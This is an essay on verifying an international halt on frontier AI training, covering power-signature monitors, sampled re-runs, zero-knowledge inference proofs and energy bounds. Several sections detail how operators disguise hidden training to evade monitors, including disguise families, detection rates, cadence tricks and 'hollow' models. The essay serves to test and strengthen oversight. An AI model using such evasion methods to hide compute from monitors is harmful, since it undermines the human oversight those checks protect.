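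The verifier could run declared inference and a small training job on the same chip, and lower the training job's share of the work step by step. The share at which the monitor starts to fail roughly measures how much training an operator could hide. Testers should try several ways of sharing the chip at each level, because detection also depends on how the two jobs share it. Kimpson's hardest case used half the chip for training, and a run that paused to keep its share to a quarter was easier to detect.

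A tool built without examples of training thus still needs them for testing. But the examples can be small, and even a five-minute run on 4,096 H100s needs no approval under the MIRI draft. The verifier could do such a run as a control at unannounced times and after every software update, and use exempted test runs for larger clusters.

### Recording the reference

Inspectors need to control the chips while they record the reference. They could start the chips from their own software, load the model from a read-only copy and choose the requests themselves, which would leave the operator little opportunity to train at the same time. Kimpson compares this to a problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can check warheads against a template but find it hard to show that the template is authentic.

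Baker and colleagues suggest recording the signatures on the verifier's own hardware. The operator couldn't corrupt such recordings, but the signatures would have to carry over from one chip to another. Kimpson's experiment used only one chip, so it can't show whether they do.

A short recording from a single day is a poor reference even if everyone is honest. For each of three days, Kimpson built a small reference from ten windows spread over about four minutes of answer generation. On average, checks against these references flagged 29% of answer generation on the other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the same recording. They used less data and a different flagging rule than the main check, so the 29% doesn't predict how often the full monitor would err. The main check used a reference drawn from several days and flagged only 0.6% of answer generation on the test day. Results for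 idling were less stable, with 9% of idle windows flagged on one day and 0.1% on another.

A commercial data center would need to declare many more than three kinds of work. Recording 50 kinds for half an hour each on five different days would take 125 hours for each type of chip. That is feasible, and Kimpson found that one model can accept several kinds of work, so the verifier wouldn't need 50 detectors. But every additional job widens the range of patterns that count as normal, which is the bigger concern. The gap between declared work and hidden training was already narrow with one small language model, and nobody knows how much would remain with 50 jobs. An agreement might have to limit each inference cluster to a short list of models and settings.

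### Re-running a sample of the answers

A signature check can show that the current looks like inference with the declared model, but not that the chip produced any particular answer. To check the answers, the verifier can re-run random samples of the declared work, taken from records that the operator can no longer change. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, network taps supply these records in enough detail to identify every forward pass, and the re-runs take place on computers with no outside connections.

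A small sample can be enough. If a fraction q of the records is false, a random sample of n records contains at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, a verifier who checks 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding a false one. The verifier needs the same number of samples whether the data center produces a million answers a day or a billion. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

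This makes it hard to disguise training time as inference. An operator whose chips spent 60% of the day answering questions and 40% training would have to invent inference records for that 40%. The invented answers would have to match what the declared model really produces, and generating them takes about as much computation as answering real requests. The operator could reduce that computation by copying old answers, so the verifier should also check that the requests are real and not duplicates.

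Re-runs don't always match the original output exactly, even when the operator is honest. A chip may add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is handling, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. The verifier has to tolerate these differences, and an operator could use that tolerance to smuggle out small amounts of data. Inference software that always adds numbers in the same order would remove this problem, but may be slower.

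Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of a re-running system. Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted the H200 in Kimpson's experiment, is building it on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing answers with those of a trusted copy of the model when the two don't match exactly. The firm describes the equipment but gives no results, so for now the case for re-running depends on the design and the sampling arithmetic, whereas the signature check has been tested in an experiment.

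### Proving which model answered

Re-running requires a copy of the weights on hardware that both sides trust, and an AI company may refuse to provide that copy. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for it, because the proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The operator publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and attaches a proof to an answer. Anyone can then check that those weights produced the answer.

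In early November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that does this for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use. The proofs are still expensive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures for a model with 400 billion weights:

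| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fingerprinting the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Chip time compared with normal inference | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load tested |

Progress has been fast. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, that many tokens take about nine seconds.

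Proving every answer would still require at least 70 extra chips for each chip that serves customers, but proving only a random sample would add almost no extra computation. Proofs for 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 47 minutes, and checking them one after another would take about an hour and a half. The operator wouldn't know in advance which requests the verifier would choose, so it would have to save everything needed to prove any of them later.

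The prototype also needs more auditing before anyone relies on it in an international agreement. Its developers used the proof checker Lean to prove the protocol secure. But according to Pogorelec, they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare the three by hand.

Even a perfect proof covers only the answer attached to it. An operator could serve the approved model, prove that it produced every answer, and train another model on the same chips at night. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of covert computation, also cite a finding that an operator can pass some proofs of inference using little computation by running a "hollow" model. A valid proof doesn't establish how busy the chips were.

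### Full-size tests that need no training

These checks have a large practical advantage over training detectors. During a halt, a verifier can test them on entire data centers and measure missed violations as well as false alarms, because many violations of the declaration involve no training. With the operator's cooperation, a test team could secretly do any of the following:

- replace the declared model with a slightly different one for an hour
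- insert invented answers into the records
- run an undeclared language model on 1,000 of the site's chips
- disconnect a network tap or leave some chips out of the inventory.

None of these needs an exemption, even on 100,000 chips. The 59 independent trials needed to support a detection rate of 95% would be expensive but feasible, and the team could vary the model, the site and the share of chips between trials. For re-running and proofs, such trials come close to the real task, because these methods check whether a record is false, and that doesn't depend on how the operator used the time saved.

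The argument is weaker for the signature check. Undeclared inference and hidden training may differ from the reference in different ways, so a monitor that catches one could still miss the other. The full-size trials would show whether the sensors, software and inspectors can handle a whole site, but small training runs next to declared inference would be needed to test whether the monitor also reacts to training. No one has yet published a test of the signature check on more than one chip, and a meter covering a whole rack might blur the differences that the probe on one cable detected.

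### How much hidden work a power meter allows

Even if every declared answer is genuine, the chips may have done other work when they weren't producing those answers. If a verifier could calculate how much energy the declared work should take, any energy use above that amount would reveal the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much an operator could hide from such a calculation.

This is difficult because arithmetic operations don't use a fixed amount of energy. On an NVIDIA A100, a 32-bit operation on unfavorable data took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an 8-bit operation on zeros took 0.79. Even when the declared work used only 16-bit numbers, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data.

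The argument starts with a verifier who knows the number of declared operations and their number format, and trusts the meter. The largest amount of hidden work follows in four steps:

1. The verifier can't object as long as the total energy is no more than an honest operator could have used. That is the declared work at its highest cost per operation, r_high, plus the highest plausible overhead for things like leakage and cooling.
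2. A cheating operator does the declared work at the lowest cost, r_low, and keeps the overhead low. This frees (r_high − r_low) × the number of declared operations, plus the range of the overhead.
3. The operator spends the freed energy on hidden operations at the lowest possible cost, r_hidden. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, is at most

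   h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + overhead range / (r_hidden × capacity).

4. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. An A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the hidden share is at most 2 × (1 − h).

The hidden operation that used the least energy took 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead varied by 41 watts, which gives an energy limit of about 2.14h + 0.26. This limit rises with h because more declared work can conceal more hidden work, while the time limit falls. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden operations are 8-bit and run faster.

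The true maximum may be lower than this upper bound, because an operator may not be able to reach all the favorable extremes at once. To see how much of the bound a cheating operator could use in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same total energy. One run did declared work on data that made it use more energy. The other did the same number of declared operations on data that required less energy, and used the difference for hidden 8-bit work. In the best case for the operator, the hidden work came to 41% of the chip's capacity.

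A verifier with more information can lower the bound considerably:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Only the total energy, the declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a measured piece of a real language model | 0.071 |
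| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The hardest to meet today is the known clock speed, because no method for observing the clock independently is ready for use. Clock speed matters because voltage changes with it and affects the energy per operation. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The assumption in the third row is also strong. Kimpson and colleagues measured two 8-bit versions of one layer from a language model and don't claim that all useful work uses as much energy.

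An operator would probably use 16-bit numbers for frontier training. If the verifier assumes the hidden work uses them, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66, which is still far too much for a halt.

Even a hidden share of 0.059 would be too much for a large site. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and offer no formula for a whole data center, but if the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide almost 6 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in about two days. Total energy is therefore useful mainly as a check on the other tools. It doesn't capture how power changes over time, which the signature check and the iteration cadence rely on. Hidden training that fits within the energy limit may still produce a suspicious power pattern.

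### Declared answers that feed hidden training

Declared inference could still contribute to banned training. A data center might generate answers for reinforcement learning and report them as ordinary customer traffic, while another site uses them to update a model. Re-running the declared work on the approved model would expose this if the answers came from updated weights, because the results wouldn't match. If the approved model produced the answers, every check would pass, and the verifier would have to find the site that does the updates.

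*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes making it hard to move the products of hidden training. Erasing the chips' memory every few minutes would destroy new weights before the operator could copy them to inference servers. Re-running enough outputs to keep hidden messages below 0.01% of capacity would stop an operator from sending secretly generated answers past the network taps. The paper's guess is that either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that finding a way around them would take at least a year unless AI greatly speeds up the research. A year would be valuable at the start of a halt, but the verifier would need to use it to improve the other tools.

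### Whether to build inference checks first

Some researchers want to put most of the effort into inference checks. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes the verification plan of AI 2040 as starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. Inference-only verification establishes that chips run nothing except permitted models. Verified training would check that a training run follows agreed rules, such as a limit on FLOP.

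There are good reasons for this order. Lui considers training verification arguably more demanding, and a verifier can test only the inference checks at full size during a halt. These checks would also make a halt cheaper. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a treaty signed today would probably require shutting data centers down, and that verification tools would let them turn back on. An operator whose chips would otherwise stay off has a strong incentive to accept probes, taps and a short list of declared models.

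Lui warns against devoting all or most technical and political effort to this approach, though she doesn't consider it useless or want everyone to switch to training verification. One reason is that inference-only checks, by definition, suit an agreement that pauses training, while training verification would allow some training to continue. If governments wanted to limit training rather than pause it, or to end a pause gradually, nobody would have built the tools they needed.

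The MIRI draft already has this problem on a small scale because it permits approved training up to 10^24 FLOP, and a cluster that does such training can't pass an inference-only check. The simplest solution would be to confine approved training to a few separate clusters with inspectors on site, and allow only declared inference everywhere else. This would work while permitted training is rare, but an inference-only check can cover less as an agreement allows more training.

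For a strict halt, starting with inference checks seems right, as long as some work on recognizing training continues. A classifier and a signature check fail for different reasons, so an alarm from both is better evidence of training than an alarm from either alone. For example, a corrupted reference can make the signature check miss training without affecting a classifier fitted elsewhere. A verifier also needs people who can run realistic training, at least to provide the positive controls.

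AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown need not wait for any of these tools. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and chip telemetry. Inspections could start much sooner than a network of untested sensors, and they would make it hard to hide a large project at those companies. But inspectors would see far more trade secrets than a current probe would expose, and they would miss projects at companies or government laboratories they don't visit. The two approaches also depend on each other, because a signature check is only as trustworthy as the people who watched the operator record its reference.

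## Testing against an operator who tries to hide training

Most of the detection rates so far were measured on training that nobody tried to hide. A state that broke a halt would design its run to evade the monitor, so the verifier needs testers who try to do the same. They can work on single chips and small servers, far below any threshold, though under the MIRI draft they would probably still need permission.

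### How to run a hostile test

1. The verifier writes down what the hiding team may control, what it knows about the tool and how long it has. For example, the team may change what the chips do but not open the meter.
2. A team that did not build the tool designs disguises. It shows that each one really trains a model, by reaching an agreed loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors).
3. An outside judge sorts the disguises into families, so that variants of one idea count as one.
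4. The developers refit the tool on ordinary work and on every family except one, and set the alarm threshold on permitted work.
5. They score the tool on the family they left out, and repeat steps 4 and 5 for each of the others.
6. They measure false alarms again, separately for each kind of permitted work.
7. The hiding team receives the refitted tool and starts the next round.

The limits in the first step are necessary because a team with no limits could cut the meter's cable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning systems against attackers, likewise tells testers to stay within a defense's stated limits. Guards or seals have to prevent any disguise that requires going beyond the team's limits.

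The sixth step is easy to forget, but it matters because a tool trained on many disguises may start to flag workloads that aren't training. This happened with the classifier that caught all of Kimpson's hidden training runs but also flagged all his prompt processing.

### Twenty families of disguise against telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari followed much of this procedure for five rounds, though they wrote the disguises themselves. In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier's internals. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected:

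| Round | Families | Fitted to ordinary work only | Refitted, disguise seen before | Refitted, disguise not seen before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 to 96% | 100% | 59 to 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 to 91% | 100% | 80 to 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 52 to 60% | 100% | 87 to 100% |
| 4, one chip | 3 | 19 to 100% | 100% | 98 to 100% |
| 4, several chips | 4 | 72 to 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, internals known | 2 | Not measured | 100% | 43 to 87% |

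The refitted classifier caught every disguise it had seen before, so testing it only on those would have shown almost nothing about how it handles new ones. On unseen disguises, it averaged 95.2% across the 18 families from the first four rounds and 92.2% across all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp give the average on unseen disguises as 98.2%, but that figure is the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection, including the disguises it had seen.

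Five of the 20 families scored below 90%, and the hardest scored 42.6%. A state that knew these results would choose the hardest family. Baker and colleagues likewise argue that a cheater attacks whichever part of the whole verification system is least likely to catch it. A test report should therefore lead with the lowest detection rate.

Even 42.6% may be too optimistic, because Rahman and Tajdari had already seen the family they left out of the fitting data, and they added new features to the classifier in response to the fifth round's attacks. A verifier can avoid this problem by having a second hiding team withhold a few families until the developers have finished.

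The results for training spread over several chips are more encouraging, since a banned run needs thousands. All four families of this kind scored at least 99.6%. But the largest server tested had only eight chips, and the attackers used only standard training software. Rahman and Tajdari say that an attacker who wrote their own low-level programs for the chip might be able to do more.

### Four disguises against a current probe

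Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on each of their 17 language models and made ten recordings of every combination, 680 in all. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the average detection rate over the models:

| Disguise | Fitted to ordinary work only | Refitted, disguise not seen before | Refitted, model not seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 74 to 92% | 100% | 100% |
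| C | 80 to 100% | 99 to 100% | 100% |
| D | 30 to 74% | 48 to 88% | 86 to 100% |
| D, with an added rule | 90 to 100% | 98 to 100% | 100% |

The last two columns show that a new disguise is harder for the classifier than a new model. A developer with limited time should therefore collect more kinds of disguise before collecting more models.

The interval of 48 to 88% for disguise D is very wide for an average over 17 models. Detection rates must have varied greatly between models, probably with some detected nearly every time and others hardly ever. An operator could choose to train a model that is hardly ever detected.

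The added rule looks for a trace of the optimizer update and raises detection of disguise D to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule to catch D after D had beaten the classifier, so this result doesn't show whether the rule helps against new disguises. Testing that would require inventing a fifth disguise and running the unchanged tool on it.

The same general kind of disguise was hardest for the classifiers in both studies. Kimpson points out that his recordings don't include it, so his signature check hasn't yet been tested against it.

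### A day of hidden training in the simulated facility

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center's power use and assumed that the operator knows the tracker, its alarm threshold and the meter's specification. They tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. The tracker still flagged at least 95% of the five-minute windows in 43 of these. Simpler detectors that look for a fixed rhythm did much worse, and one disguise hid 88% of windows from them without slowing the training.

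Two versions of that disguise also worked against the tracker. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs with each, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run:

| Version | Windows hidden | Runs caught in 1 hour | In 6 hours | In 24 hours | Extra computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |
| Stronger | 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

Catching 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day would not satisfy the example claim, which requires catching 95% of runs before they reach 10^23 FLOP. A run on 4,096 H100s gets there in 17 hours, when the tracker would have caught between 75% and 87%. A run on 100,000 chips gets there in 42 minutes, when the tracker would have caught fewer than 44%.

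The 87% is also an average over simulated runs with random cadences. An operator who knows the tracker could pick a cadence at which it works badly, and the detection rate could then be close to zero.

A more sophisticated analysis of the same readings helps only a little. Kimpson and colleagues tried a statistic that adds up the evidence from all possible paths through the recording instead of using only the best one, and it raised detection of single windows from 28% to 36% for the stronger version. A verifier probably needs another kind of measurement to do much better.

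### What hiding costs the operator

Disguising a training run can make the chips process fewer tokens per second or make the model improve less for each token. The combined effect is the extra computation or chip time needed to reach the same loss.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises reduced the number of training tokens per second by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary training of all the weights, so the same amount of training takes 39 to 226% longer. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much their disguises slowed training, so some that fooled their classifier may be too slow to be useful.

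Neither version tested in the simulated facility reduced training speed, so Kimpson and colleagues measured how much less a small language model with 30 million weights learned under each disguise. They trained it on 400 million tokens three times per disguise, then calculated how many tokens ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. Ordinary training needed about 207 million to match the stronger version, so that disguise required 93% more tokens. The attacker could reduce this to 81% by retuning the training settings.

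The stronger version also had much lower overhead. An attacker who searches longer may find a disguise that hides training better with even less overhead, so the 81% overhead of the best disguise found so far is not a lower limit.

If training methods keep improving threefold a year, as the MIRI draft assumes, seven months of progress would offset the 93% overhead of disguising a run, though a halt on research would slow that progress. The overhead still gives the verifier more time. On 100,000 H100s, a disguised run would need about 13 hours instead of 7 to match an ordinary run of 10^24 FLOP.

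Doubling the cost of a large run might deter a company from cheating. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it wouldn't deter actors with other motives, who can pay and can wait. A state that believes its security depends on the model is likely to be one of them.

### Does the cost carry over to large runs?

The small model took about 7 × 10^16 FLOP to train, and the ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, about 14 million times higher. Kimpson and colleagues say it is an open question whether hiding training would add similar overhead for frontier models. Measuring that overhead directly would require a training run that the ban prohibits.

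The paper gives a formula for the cost, whose main input is the gradient noise scale (B_noise), a measure of the variation between gradients. For the weaker version, the formula predicted 163%, but the measured cost was 267%. For the stronger version, with the same noise scale, it gives only about 25%, but the measured cost was 93%. Errors this large for the small model make the formula a poor basis for predicting the cost in a large one.

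Research on ordinary training gives mixed evidence about the formula's input, the noise scale. *OpenGNS* (2026), a collection of noise-scale measurements, found similar values in models of different sizes at the same loss. Small models could therefore stand in for larger ones, but only down to the lowest loss a small model can reach, and frontier models reach much lower losses.

The noise scale is meant to estimate the critical batch size, beyond which adding more data to each training step brings little benefit. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured both in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. If this holds for frontier models, the formula would make hiding their training look harder than it is.

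*Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data, and cites an earlier fit in which it grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.47. By that fit, the critical batch size would be about 117 times as large at 10 trillion tokens as at 400 million. Developers also use larger batches in larger runs, so it isn't clear whether hiding training would become cheaper or more expensive.

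The 93 to 267% range therefore can't be extrapolated to frontier-size models. It is evidence that these two disguises added a lot of overhead in one small model, and a verifier should not assume any minimum overhead when deciding whether a tool is good enough.

Measurements on larger models could improve on this without breaking the ban. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, each model below is ten times as large as the one before and takes 100 times as much computation:

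| Weights | Tokens | FLOP per run | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 400 million | 7 × 10^16 | No approval needed |
| 300 million | 4 billion | 7 × 10^18 | No approval needed |
| 3 billion | 40 billion | 7 × 10^20 | No approval needed |
| 30 billion | 400 billion | 7 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| 300 billion | 4 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | Banned |

Testers would train each model with and without the disguise, predict how much less efficient the disguise would make training at the next size, and check the prediction. The formula in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) could help because it predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of training steps and the batch size, and developers can fit it to runs with inefficient settings. If the fourth size were approved, the largest test would be within a factor of 14 of the ban's threshold. The tests would then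 cover the smallest banned runs fairly well, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would still be more than a thousand times larger than anything tested.

### Whether to keep the tool secret

Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that keeping a classifier's internals secret helps it detect disguised training. Their classifier detected an average of 95.2% of unseen disguises from attackers without access to its internals, but only 65% from those with access. They call the second case a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the governing agency and stealing the classifier.

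*whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* takes the opposite view. It argues that two states that distrust each other will both insist on inspecting a tool that could be used to accuse them of cheating, so the operator would get the tool under the agreement without having to steal it. This seems right for an international halt, because a state could not easily accept shutdowns based on a program it had never seen. A tool run by one country's regulator might stay secret for a while.

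Kerckhoffs's principle, a similar rule in security engineering, is that a system should remain secure even if everyone knows its design. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that tests in which the attacker has full knowledge of a defense have become the most common kind because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure the defense most accurately. If a secret tool leaks, the verifier may never find out, and the operator could then practice against a copy in private until a disguise worked.

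The verifier should therefore accept a tool only on its results against a team that knows everything about it. The verifier can still keep some things secret without weakening the test. The LessWrong post suggests the times of measurements and the random choice of samples. The verifier can change these after every inspection, unlike the design of a classifier.

Testers also have to decide whether to publish their disguises. Rahman and Tajdari released the programs for their disguises and invited others to defeat the classifier, which is reasonable while no halt is in force and the tools need improvement. Gargiulo and Kulp released all their recordings, including recordings of disguised training, partly to help others develop and test stronger disguises. During a halt, testers could publish recordings and detection rates but give the programs only to approved teams.

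### When to stop, and what remains unknown

Improving scores may only mean that the attackers keep working in the same way. In Rahman and Tajdari's first four rounds, the lowest score on an unseen disguise rose from 59% to 80%, 87% and then 98%. In the fifth round, the attackers had access to the internals, and the score fell to 43%. Had the tests stopped after four rounds, the attackers would have seemed to be running out of ideas.

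A verifier could instead set a stopping rule in advance. For example, three independent teams might each get full access to the tool for six months, and testing would end if none of them could push the detection rate below 95%. If any team succeeded, the tool would go back to the developers and the testing period would start over with a new team. Rahman and Tajdari want more rounds with full access, to learn whether the classifier becomes generally harder to fool or the attacker can always win.

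No number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. The statistics of repeated trials don't help here because they depend on future cases resembling a random sample of past ones, and an operator doesn't choose hiding methods at random.

A limit that covers every possible disguise has to come from physics or the rules of the agreement. The energy calculation by Kimpson and colleagues gives a physical limit, but it is far too loose for a halt. A rule that operators must declare all work narrows their options for disguising training.

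Using several sensors also makes hiding harder. Four of Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families kept the host computer's processor so busy that power use outside the graphics chip rose to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. A cheap meter at the wall detected this extra power use, which the chip's own counters could not measure. However, a verifier should not multiply two tools' miss rates as if the tools failed independently. Telemetry and the current probe had the most trouble with the same kind of disguise, so a run that escapes one may well escape the other.

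## Accepting the tool and renewing the acceptance

No number of tests can show that a tool will detect every way of disguising training, so at some point governments that distrust each other have to decide that the evidence is good enough. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a similar question in early 1963. To verify a ban on all nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

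Rival states can avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on the pass marks before anyone knows the results. Otherwise a state that wants the agreement to fail can always ask for more testing, because every tool has some untested weakness. Daley's example is cavity decoupling, which muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents of a test ban could emphasize the assumptions that favored the cheater. For an AI monitor, the states could agree that testers will try any newly proposed disguise within sixty days, and that a disguise counts against the tool only if the testers can use it to train a model without setting off an alarm.

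### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Single chips and servers | The tool recognizes training on the tested chip types, including in another laboratory's recordings | It works on thousands of chips or with a slow building meter |
| Ladder of cluster sizes | Signal and noise grow as predicted, up to about the largest size tested | It works on far larger clusters or with other power equipment |
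| Archived runs | It detects ordinary full-size training at companies whose records the developers never saw | It detects disguised training or training on later chips |
| Exempted test runs | Predictions from smaller clusters hold at full size | It has a precisely known detection rate |
| Permitted inference at full scale | It rarely raises false alarms on the kinds of work tested | It detects training |
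| Hostile tests | Teams with full knowledge of the tool and a stated budget could not beat it | A state with more time, money or ideas could not beat it |

Under the example claim, the tool must raise an alarm before 10^23 FLOP in 95% of runs on 4,096 or more chips, and raise at most one false alarm in 7,000 days. Measurements in working data centers can show, almost on their own, whether it meets the false-alarm limit. Detection needs several kinds of evidence, and the hardest case is a disguised run on a very large cluster. At least one exempted run should therefore use the best disguise the hostile teams have found, with the updates discarded as usual.

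Good results in one row of the table shouldn't make up for bad results in another. A tool that detects every archived run but only 43% of runs with one known disguise has failed, because a violator would use that disguise.

The written acceptance should list separately what the testers measured, what they predicted and what nobody tested. For example, it might list H100 clusters of up to 4,096 chips as measured, larger ones of up to 100,000 chips as predicted, and AMD chips as untested and not covered. Both governments would then know which clusters still need inspectors.

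### Joint teams and sealed answers

Under a mutual halt, each government monitors its rival and is monitored in turn, so each worries about both missing its rival's training and being falsely accused. These shared worries make it easier to arrange a fair test. Each side can choose half of the test material, including training it expects the tool to miss and permitted jobs it expects to cause false alarms.

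However, a state that plans to cheat would keep its best way of disguising training secret, so the test program should also hire attackers who work for neither government and pay them for every disguise that evades detection.

The people who run the tool must not know when training takes place. A blind trial could go like this:

1. Two schedulers, one from each side, stay at the site without outside contact. Each picks a secret random number. They exchange cryptographic fingerprints of the numbers before revealing them, so neither can change a number after seeing the other's.
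2. A program combines the two numbers to draw the order of training and permitted work.
3. The schedulers add a long random code to the schedule and publish the fingerprint of the result.
4. The cluster carries out the schedule. The tool's team publishes its list of alarms.
5. The schedulers then release the schedule and the code. Anyone can check them against the fingerprint and count the errors.

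The random code is necessary because twelve recordings, six of each kind, have only 924 possible orders. Without the code, a laptop could compute the fingerprint of every order in less than a second and find the right one.

Both sides also have to trust the sensor. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* raised the idea of open-source sensor designs, which would help an operator confirm that a sensor can't send more information than intended. Each side could build its own sensor from the same design and attach it to the same cable. If the readings differ by more than, say, 2%, neither set should count until engineers find the cause.

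Researchers from China and Western countries have started to work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discusses how to advance research on verification that both countries can trust. In their view, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both sides accept will take more testing and contact with public authorities and industry. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Chinese scholar Dong makes a related case for AI safety in general. Dong favors replicable tests by third parties and notes that cryptography can prove an event to outsiders without revealing a model's weights. These are researchers' views, and neither government has committed to them.

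A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more cautious about joint work. It argues that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and recommends that the two countries work on AI safety in parallel. Much of a test program could be done this way. Each country could run the same finished tool on its own servers and small clusters, following the same protocol, and exchange the recordings. A joint team would then repeat a few randomly chosen tests, because either side could have left out its failures.

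Daley also suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ways to verify a complete nuclear test ban before governments had agreed on one. Its methods later became part of the treaty's verification system, but the work took two decades. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of testing and revision.

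### How more assurance exposes more secrets

States need information about each other to check compliance, but they can use the same information to gain a military advantage. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) concludes that better monitoring technology therefore doesn't always make arms control easier. Daley argues that with AI the problem can be self-reinforcing. A state that fears espionage restricts access to its data centers, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. Better analysis may not help, because a program that finds more violations in a power recording can also find more secrets in it, even if the recording is years old.

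Daley considers an agreement under which states continue large training runs but declare them. Power recordings could then reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. A halt would leave fewer such secrets because nobody would be training large models. But the same data centers may also be used for intelligence and military work, and a meter would show when their chips are busy and how often they break down.

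Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody has shown that this is possible against a hostile state.

The output from a building's power meter can be very small. A sealed computer next to the meter could run the tracker and send out one bit every five minutes, showing whether there is an alarm. This would be 288 bits a day, compared with about 55 million for the full recording, and the operator could read every message. The recording would stay at the site in a safe that opens only with keys from both sides. After ninety days without an alarm, both sides would watch it being destroyed. The ninety days are a compromise, because the verifier could no longer search old recordings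 with better methods once they were destroyed.

Some analyses need the full recordings from many sites. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified and that can compute on private data without exposing it. Such a center could also run the blind trials on sealed archives. The two sides would have to build it first, so early tests should not depend on it.

The states can also limit exposure by choosing the least revealing sensor that passes. If a building meter and a current probe both meet the claim for a given cluster, the meter is the better choice even if the probe is more accurate.

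### What an alarm should trigger

As Kimpson suggests, an alarm should start an investigation, as an anomaly does under nuclear safeguards. The investigation has to be fast. If the alarm comes at 10^23 FLOP, a run on 4,096 H100s needs another six days to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24, but a run on 100,000 needs only about six hours. Daley cautions that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

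At a site with 100,000 chips, the response could go like this:

1. Within ten minutes, the sealed computer saves the recording and alerts both sides. From then on, the operator must keep all its logs and may not move any model weights out of the building.
2. Within an hour, the operator explains what the chips were doing. Inspectors check the meter with an artificial load and compare the recording with permitted jobs that are known to look like training.
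3. Within four hours, inspectors clamp fast probes on a random sample of chips and re-run some of the declared work.
4. If the alarm is still unexplained after five hours, the operator pauses the chips.
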